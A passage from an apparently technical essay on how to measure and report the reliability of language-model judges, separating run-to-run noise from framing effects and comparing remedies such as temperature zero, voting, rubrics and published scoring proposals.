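Each design has twelve calls, so run noise contributes the same amount to each. The rest of the error can be reduced only by using more framings. Even an unlimited number of runs under one framing would leave an error variance of 0.09, whereas a single call under each of three framings gives 0.083.

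The design with twelve framings has the smallest error, but an evaluator can't use it to tell where the error comes from. If an item gets an unusual rating in its only run under some framing, the cause could be the framing or noise, and as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, only repeated trials can separate the two. She therefore needs a small trial with repeats before deciding how to allocate her calls.

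Two runs under each of two framings are enough to estimate both components. The differences between runs of the same prompt give the run variance. For each item, she subtracts the average rating under one framing from the average under the other. The variance of these gaps across items is $2\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{framing}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, which would be 0.34 in the example, so she can solve for the item-by-framing component. The average gap is the signed shift. For categorical verdicts, excess disagreement plays a similar role. Results from two framings are little help in predicting the effect of a third, though, and Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that even three framings give an imprecise estimate of the variation between wordings.

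If the evaluator compares scores with a fixed pass mark instead of with each other, she has to add the framing component, divided by $m$, to the error variance, because a framing that lowers every rating by a point can make many items fail.

Researchers often convert the error variance into a reliability coefficient, which is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and error variances. The coefficient therefore depends on which items they chose. With three framings and four runs each, it is 0.96 if the item variance is 1, but 0.70 if the items are more alike and their variance is 0.1. Zhu simulated a judge that gets 4.72 per cent of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. A related coefficient, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the judged answers differed in quality. The error variance itself is a better guide to whether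 a remedy has worked.

### When framings aren't interchangeable

The formula treats the framings as random draws from a larger set of equally suitable ones. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly, treating a basic prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and one modelled on document retrieval as a sample of commonly used strategies. But three strategies chosen because they are different aren't a random sample, so the variation between them may be larger or smaller than that between the prompts other people use.

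Choi and colleagues argue that a restructured prompt is a new measuring instrument. If so, averaging its scores with those of the original combines two different measurements, which is a good reason to average only over wordings that the evaluator would accept as substitutes for each other. For example, an average of an investor's and an activist's view of a company wouldn't represent either view.

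The order of two candidates is a special case because only two orders are possible. If an evaluator uses both equally often, a constant preference for one position cancels completely instead of shrinking by half.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator will keep using all $m$ framings. Zhu points out that a judge in regular use usually has only one wording, so its scores include the error from that wording. In the example, a company that tests three wordings and then adopts one has an error variance of at least 0.09, not 0.03. The test measures the error but doesn't reduce it. However, the company could use the results to choose the wording whose scores are closest to the average of all three, or closest to ratings by qualified people.

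Sometimes the wording defines the standard, as when an exam board has official marking instructions. It may then not matter how an essay would score under different instructions. In that case the relevant error comes only from variation between runs, and twelve runs reduce it to 0.013. Most evaluators aren't in this position, because they picked one wording from many they would have accepted.

### Matching the remedy to the error

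This table compares the main remedies:

| Remedy | Run-to-run noise | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Usually much lower | Can change more verdicts |
| Averaging or voting over repeats | Lower | Same shift in average ratings, but can change more majority verdicts |
| Averaging over several wordings | Lower, as with the same number of repeats | Smaller effect of wording |
| Showing both orders | Lower, because of the extra call | Cancels position bias or turns it into ties |
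| Hiding the source | No direct effect | Removes the effect of a stated source |
| Written rubric | Unclear | Probably smaller, though the evidence also includes noise |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Often higher | Mixed |

The best remedy depends on the judge. Feng, Meng and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement between verdicts on the same item came from the wording, the order of the candidates, the interaction between the two, and repeated calls. On one set of 50 comparisons, repeated calls accounted for 76 per cent of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest part came from the order of the candidates. Extra runs would therefore help the Qwen and OpenAI judges much more than the other two.

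### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run noise but can make the effect of framing more visible. Feng, Meng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 comparisons under 48 wordings and in both orders. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 35.4 to 0.6 per cent, while the wording component rose from 0.011 to 0.054 and the order component from 0.055 to 0.178.

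The invented judge whose probability of "safe" was 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another is an extreme case. At temperature zero, it always answers "safe" under the first wording and never under the second, so all the variation in its answers comes from the framing.

Qwen did better than that, because many wordings favoured the same candidate. Two calls with different wordings agreed 57 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 71 per cent at zero. Temperature zero made its verdicts more consistent overall, but repeating a prompt could no longer reveal or reduce most of the remaining disagreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found no gain in accuracy from turning sampling off.

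### Voting

*The Coin Flip Judge?* roughly estimates how many votes a judge needs. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times, and the majority of the 50 votes served as the reference verdict. A single vote matched the reference 86.6 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent agreement took 3 votes on average, and reaching 95 per cent took 11.

These averages combine two very different groups of questions. For the 14 questions on which verdicts rarely changed, 3 votes were enough to reach 95 per cent. For the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90 per cent, and 50 were not enough for 95. This roughly matches the arithmetic of majority voting. If a judge picks A 90 per cent of the time, A wins a vote of three 97 per cent of the time. If it picks A 70 per cent of the time, it takes about 15 votes in total for A to win with 95 per cent probability,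 and at 60 per cent it takes about 65.

The order of the answers varied at random between calls, so the votes didn't measure run-to-run noise alone. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them the votes split evenly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests that variation in OpenAI's service was probably responsible, but the random order may explain some of the inconsistency, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also split its votes about evenly.

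More votes also don't guarantee the same verdict under another prompt. On ten of the questions, each judge voted 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdicts differed on 2 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 3 for GPT-4.1-mini. With only ten questions, the GPT-4.1-mini result is compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If a judge picks one answer 55 per cent of the time, two rounds of 20 votes under the same prompt will produce opposite winners about 29 per cent of the time. The experiment didn't repeat the 20 votes under an unchanged prompt, so it can't show how many of the five differences came from the wording.

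Taking the majority can make a framing effect larger. Suppose a judge picks A 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another. The excess disagreement is 4 percentage points for single verdicts and 26 points for majorities of 11 votes. With enough votes, the majorities under the two wordings differ almost every time. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the share of votes for each answer, since the gap between the wordings stays at about 20 points regardless of the number of votes.

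### Several wordings and both orders

Spreading votes over several wordings reduces both noise and the effect of any one wording. An evaluator can find out which kind of disagreement remains by increasing the number of calls. Feng, Meng and colleagues did this with two published methods for combining verdicts. With PGED, which merges several sets of preferences into one ranking, doubling the calls reduced disagreement between prompts from 18.3 to 11.0 per cent, so much of it was noise. With TrustJudge, which averages the probabilities of the possible verdicts over both orders, the disagreement barely changed, so most of it came from the wording.

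An evaluator who can make four calls to a model can use two wordings of the prompt, each with the options in both orders, or four wordings, two in each order. Both plans cancel a constant preference for one position. Using four wordings gives a smaller error when the wording itself has a larger effect than its interaction with the order. The choice made little difference across ten settings, where the plan that Feng, Meng and colleagues chose from trial data was within 1.8 percentage points of the accuracy of either plan used throughout.

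Showing a judge the answers in both orders can turn position bias into ties, but it doesn't help the judge tell which answer is better. When Feng, Meng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of four-vote groups that split two against two rose from 19 to 39 per cent. Across several sets of items, they found 929 such ties at temperature 0, and in 905 of them all four votes went to whichever answer was shown first.

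Suppose a judge always picks the better answer when it comes first but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. If the judge votes twice in each order, the better answer can't lose, but 64 per cent of comparisons end in a tie. With the same four votes, a judge that has no position bias and picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time ties in 35 per cent of comparisons and chooses the worse answer in 18 per cent. Which judge is preferable depends on how harmful it is to leave a comparison undecided.

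The same trade-off appeared in Qwen's results. At temperature zero, wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points. Estimated accuracy fell by 1.9 points if ties counted as no decision, but rose by 8.0 points if ties were settled by a coin toss. The intervals for both accuracy changes include zero. An evaluator should therefore choose a rule for ties before looking at the results.

### Hiding the source

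If a text's source is irrelevant to the question, leaving it out of the prompt is better than averaging over different sources. Germani and Spitale found that DeepSeek Reasoner gave lower ratings when a text was attributed to "a person from China" than when no source was given. Averaging the two sets of ratings would leave half of that drop, whereas using only the ratings without a source would remove all of it.

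Even when the author's name is hidden, the style or content of a text may reveal who wrote it. Hiding the name can also remove relevant information, so an evaluator should first decide whether the source matters to her question.

### Rubrics and reasoning

A written list of criteria, or rubric, may help a judge apply the same standard to every answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* using SAGE, a collection of 650 questions with six answers each. For every question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers measured the share of pairs on which the two orders give incompatible verdicts, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts.

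In the harder version of SAGE, one model wrote all six answers. Even the best of the 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave incompatible verdicts on 25 per cent of pairs. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for all the comparisons, incompatible verdicts fell by 16.1 per cent and ranking violations by 11.0 per cent. These are relative reductions, so a 40 per cent rate of incompatible verdicts would fall to about 34 per cent.

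Feng, Wang and colleagues conclude that without fixed written criteria, judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. This is plausible, but written criteria might have helped even if they had varied between pairs. Part of the improvement could also come from lower run-to-run noise, because each order was normally judged only once and the measure does not separate noise from position bias. The noise was probably small. In a separate check with 20 calls per pair, at least 97 per cent of verdicts matched the most common one. If other judges were as stable, noise would account for at most about 6 percentage points of incompatible verdicts.

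A rubric that the model writes itself also comes from a single run. Another run might produce different criteria and a different ranking, and using one rubric throughout hides this variation. An evaluator can check for it by generating several rubrics for the same question, or avoid it by having an expert write the rubric.

Adding worked examples to a prompt can reduce one framing effect and increase another. In an exploratory test by Feng, Meng and colleagues, prompts with worked examples lowered Qwen's wording component from 0.0034 to 0.0001 but raised its order component from 0.098 to 0.167, compared with prompts that only paraphrased the instruction.

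The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In SAGE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning setting rose from low to high. Asking for a verdict without an explanation made most judges less consistent on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by about 52 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed about the same or improved.

But reasoning can increase run-to-run noise. On 32 comparisons, Feng, Meng and colleagues found that letting Gemma4-31B-IT reason raised disagreement between repeated calls from 1.3 to 9.3 per cent. Its verdicts also seemed to move closer to the correct answers, though the sample was small. On 80 further comparisons, reasoning again raised disagreement, by 5.3 percentage points.

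These results don't necessarily conflict, because SAGE combines noise with position bias, and reasoning could reduce the bias by more than it increases the noise. If reasoning makes verdicts more accurate, the extra noise may be acceptable, since an evaluator can average it out with more calls.

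## How should the two be reported together?

On the coherence task in JudgeSense, two judges look almost equally sensitive to wording if an evaluator compares only their ratings under two instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B kept the same rating for 70.4 per cent of summaries, and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 72.0 per cent. Their repeats are very different:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Excess disagreement (95% interval) |
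|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.704 | 0.976 | 27.2 points (21.6 to 32.8) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.720 | 0.742 | 2.2 points (−3.2 to 7.6) |

Qwen3-32B nearly always repeats its rating when the prompt is unchanged, so most of the disagreement among its ratings comes from differences in wording. The evaluator has to average over several wordings, or choose one and state which.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gives inconsistent answers to about a quarter of identical requests, which is too often for Bellibatlu and colleagues to interpret its 2.2-point result. An evaluator would need to run each prompt more times to tell whether the noise hides a framing effect.

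Ranked by excess disagreement, DeepSeek V4 Pro is far ahead. Ranked by repeat agreement, Qwen3-32B is.

### The case for a single score

Someone choosing among twenty judges may not want to compare sixty figures. With one score per judge, she can sort the list, set a pass mark and discard the worst candidates quickly. A single score also makes it harder for a developer to advertise a repeat agreement of 0.976 and leave out the 0.704.

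Agreement across wordings could serve as that score. It is easy to interpret as the chance that two people who word a request differently and each run it once will get the same verdict, and it counts noise and framing alike. But the two judges above get nearly the same score although they need different remedies, and a judge that answers "safe" to everything gets a perfect 1.

Weng and colleagues propose a more elaborate figure for safety judges, the Policy Invariance Score:

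$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,E + 0.3\,(1-R_{\text{dir}}) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr)$$

Here $E$ is the excess disagreement averaged over equivalent rewrites of the policy, with negative values counted as zero. $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of changed verdicts that go in the expected direction when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. $U$ is the share of all changed verdicts that are "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear records under equivalent rewrites. For GPT-5.4-mini, $E$ is 0.011, $R_{\text{dir}}$ is 0.992 and $U$ is 0.18. The sum in the square brackets is 0.061, and the score is 0.70.

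The score runs from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues call a judge robust if it scores at least 0.8, moderate if at least 0.6, fragile if at least 0.4, and unreliable below that.

| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Excess disagreement | Unreasonable share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 31% | 0.47 |
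| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 to 26.6 points | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

Gemini has a range because its score depends on whether its unreadable replies count as missing or as changed verdicts.

### What the score hides

Excess disagreement has the largest weight in the formula but little effect on the results, because its values are a few hundredths, while the unreasonable share, $U$, lies between 0.18 and 0.43. $U$ therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the points that GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and DeepSeek lose, and for all the points that Sol loses.

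This is a problem because $U$ is a share of the changed verdicts, even when very few have changed. Suppose two judges each label 200 records under five rewrites, which gives 1,000 comparisons per judge. The first changes only 4 verdicts, but 3 of the changes are unreasonable. The second changes 200, of which 40 are unreasonable, and it gives different verdicts on identical prompts so often that its excess is zero. If both respond to a lenient policy in the right direction, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.70. Sol's "fragile" rating arose in the same way, since equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repeats did.

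The unreasonable share, $U$, also depends on which records a judge received. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous records, while two-thirds of Sol's were clear. If changed verdicts were spread randomly across the records, $U$ would be about 30 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 40 per cent for Sol. That difference would change the score by 0.15, almost as much as GPT-5.4-mini's lead of 0.16.

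An improvement in one component of the score can outweigh a deterioration in another, although Weng and colleagues argue that nobody can game the score by trading one fault against another, because it falls whenever any component gets worse. Under their second policy, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess of 6.1 points and Haiku only 0.5, yet GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.64 and Haiku 0.57, because a smaller share of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were unreasonable. When they collected the original policy's data again, DeepSeek's excess rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.0 points, while its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. The published scores have no intervals, so it is unclear how much of the score's rise is due to chance.

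The formula omits repeat disagreement, and GPT-5.4-mini has the best score in the table despite being the noisiest judge. Noise can even raise the score, because extra changes on ambiguous records reduce the unreasonable share. The formula also omits how many verdicts change when the policy becomes more lenient. A judge that changes one verdict out of 200, in the right direction, has a perfect $R_{\text{dir}}$. If it also changes only one verdict under the rewrites, on an ambiguous record, its score is almost 1, although it practically ignores the policy.

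The weights are a judgement about how harmful each fault is, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the four small judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every case. That test didn't include Sol, which does better than GPT-5.4-mini on excess disagreement and direction and worse only on the unreasonable share. Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would fall close to zero. The multiplier affects the labels but not the ranking. With a multiplier of 3, GPT-5.4-mini would score 0.82 and count as robust, and Sol would score 0.72 and count as moderate.

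They publish the components beside the score, so a reader can apply other weights or ignore the total. They also suggest fitting the weights to outcomes that matter, such as errors confirmed by experts or unstable deployment decisions, and expect the weights to differ between applications. Until someone does this, the score may be useful for a first look at a long list of judges, but the components are a much better basis for choosing a judge.

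### Four published proposals

The full version of Weng and colleagues' proposal is the *Judge Card*, a form that the publisher of a safety benchmark would fill in for its judge. It identifies the model version, test date, policy and records. It also lists the temperature, the output format, the rule for reading replies and the number of repeats. The results include excess disagreement for each type of rewrite, the number of changes in each direction and the number of unreadable replies. The card should name the policy because the ranking of the judges changed between the two policies.

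Norman and colleagues recommend a shorter procedure of five steps, which they call a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol:

1. Report agreement with human labels after correcting for chance, using Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
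5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Their own results support the steps on accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 84.1 per cent of the human preferences in MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.465, which still ranked fifth among the 21 judges. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark correct answers, its kappa was 0.283 and it ranked 20th.

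The fifth step identifies Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges that were very repeatable but strongly biased by position. But it is too narrow to be a general test. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's position bias was only 0.047, well under the limit, yet swapping the answers changed 12.7 per cent of its verdicts. The procedure also doesn't involve rewording the instruction, and Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt throughout.

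Yorke recommends that anyone who relies on individual verdicts choose a few plausible alternative setups in advance. The evaluator then reports which setups she tested and how much each one changed the aggregate score and the individual outcomes. She also repeats every setup unchanged and reports how much the score and the outcomes changed between the two runs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' main advice is to look at repeat agreement first and, when it is low, to treat a small excess as uninformative. This is sensible, but low repeat agreement doesn't cast the same doubt on a large excess, such as the 28.2 points for Yorke's label-only setup.

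The proposals cover different parts of the problem:

| | Weng and colleagues | Norman and colleagues | Yorke | Bellibatlu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Safety policy | Order of answers | Criteria, output format, task description | Wording of instruction |
| Repeats | Original policy only | One prompt, both orders | Every setup | Both wordings |
| Excess disagreement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
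| Direction of change | Yes | Size of position bias only | Yes | Not in the main score |
| Missing outputs | Yes | Not among the five steps | Yes | Yes, with refusals separate |
| Accuracy | No field on the card | Yes | Not measured | Yes |

Apart from the second column, these proposals would give readers most of what they need to separate noise from framing effects. Only Norman and colleagues' procedure makes accuracy its first requirement.

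### A minimum report

A useful report can be short if each line adds information that the others don't give. It starts with the setup, the items, and the number and timing of the runs, so that the reader knows what produced the verdicts. It also gives the framings the evaluator compared and says whether each one should have changed the verdict.

The next lines are repeat agreement for each framing, agreement across framings and the excess. The excess is the difference between the other two, but printing all three shows whether a small excess comes from a steady judge or a noisy one. The signed shift shows whether the changes favour one verdict, which the excess can't show. Each estimate needs an interval. The last two lines give the missing outputs and accuracy against an outside standard. Leaving out the missing outputs can make a judge look better than it is.

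Yorke's comparison of the default instructions with the accuracy-first criteria fills in most of these lines for GPT-4.1:

| Line | GPT-4.1, default against accuracy-first |
|---|---|
| Setup | Version of 14 April 2025, hosted, temperature zero; one pair of answers per call; reasoning, then one of five labels; average of both orders |
| Items | 500 Arena-Hard prompts with fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini |
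| Runs | Three with default, two with accuracy-first, all on one day in October 2026 |
| Should the verdict hold? | Not always, because the criteria differ. Equivalent rewrite: not tested |
| Repeat agreement | Default 78.8% (75.9 to 81.6); accuracy-first 80.7% (no interval in the main results) |
| Agreement across framings | 73.1% (70.0 to 76.0) |
| Excess disagreement | 6.7 points (4.4 to 9.1) |
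| Signed shift | −0.49 points out of 100 (−1.90 to 0.95) |
| Missing outputs | 4 unreadable replies in 17,000 calls over all eight setups |
| Accuracy | Not reported, except for four prompts with answers that Yorke could check |

The experiment didn't include an equivalent rewrite, so the 6.7 points don't establish that GPT-4.1 is sensitive to mere wording. The model may have been responding properly to new criteria. The experiment also lacks an accuracy figure, so it can't show which set of criteria gave better verdicts.

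Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave the correct verdict on 75.1 per cent of JudgeBench comparisons, with a kappa of 0.487. Those results belong in a separate report, not in the last line of this one, because the study used a different prompt and different items, and both can affect accuracy.

The work is modest for an evaluator who already has a set of items. The four-call design needs eight calls per item if the judge compares two answers in both orders, or 1,600 calls for 200 pairs of answers. Each additional framing adds two runs. Measuring accuracy often takes the most work, since someone has to supply the correct labels.

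### Which figures matter for which use

To rank two systems, an evaluator needs to compare both the signed shift and the movement between repeats with the gap between the systems. In Yorke's default setup, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.45 against o3-mini, 3.45 points above a draw. Asking for the label alone removed that lead, but an unchanged repeat and the accuracy-first criteria did not.

Someone who uses the verdicts as labels, for example to train another model, needs agreement on individual items. Repeat agreement indicates whether several votes per item would help, and excess disagreement indicates whether she should spread those votes over several wordings. It also helps to separate reversals from moves into or out of a tie. When Yorke repeated the default setup, most changes were moves into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0 per cent of prompts. With the accuracy-first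 criteria, the winner reversed on 5.1 per cent, 3.3 points more than repeats would explain (interval 2.0 to 4.6). If the trainer discards ties, a repeat will therefore change which prompts are in her training set much more often than it contradicts a label.

Flagging unsafe behaviour is the most demanding use, because unsafe records are often rare and an average over all records can hide serious instability. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 records in two identical runs and flags 100 each time, but only 75 records are flagged in both. The runs disagree on 50 records, so repeat agreement is 99.5 per cent, even though a quarter of the records flagged in the first run are not flagged in the second. Suppose also that the judge flags 100 records after a change of wording, but only 50 of them were flagged in the first run. Disagreement is then 1 per cent, which exceeds the repeat disagreement by only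 half a percentage point. A report on such a judge should therefore include the share of flagged records that are flagged again, under the same framing and under another.

The direction of a change also matters, because a verdict that moves from "unsafe" to "safe" may let a dangerous action through, while the opposite change gives a reviewer an extra record to read. An overall accuracy figure combines the two errors, so the evaluator should report both the share of unsafe records that the judge misses and the share of safe records that it flags.

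She also has to decide what happens when the judge returns no usable verdict. Weng and colleagues had no usable set of repeats for 55 of the 300 records that Gemini 3 Flash judged, because some replies were malformed. A monitoring system would let those records pass unread if it treated such replies as "safe", and would send them all to a reviewer if it treated them as "unsafe".
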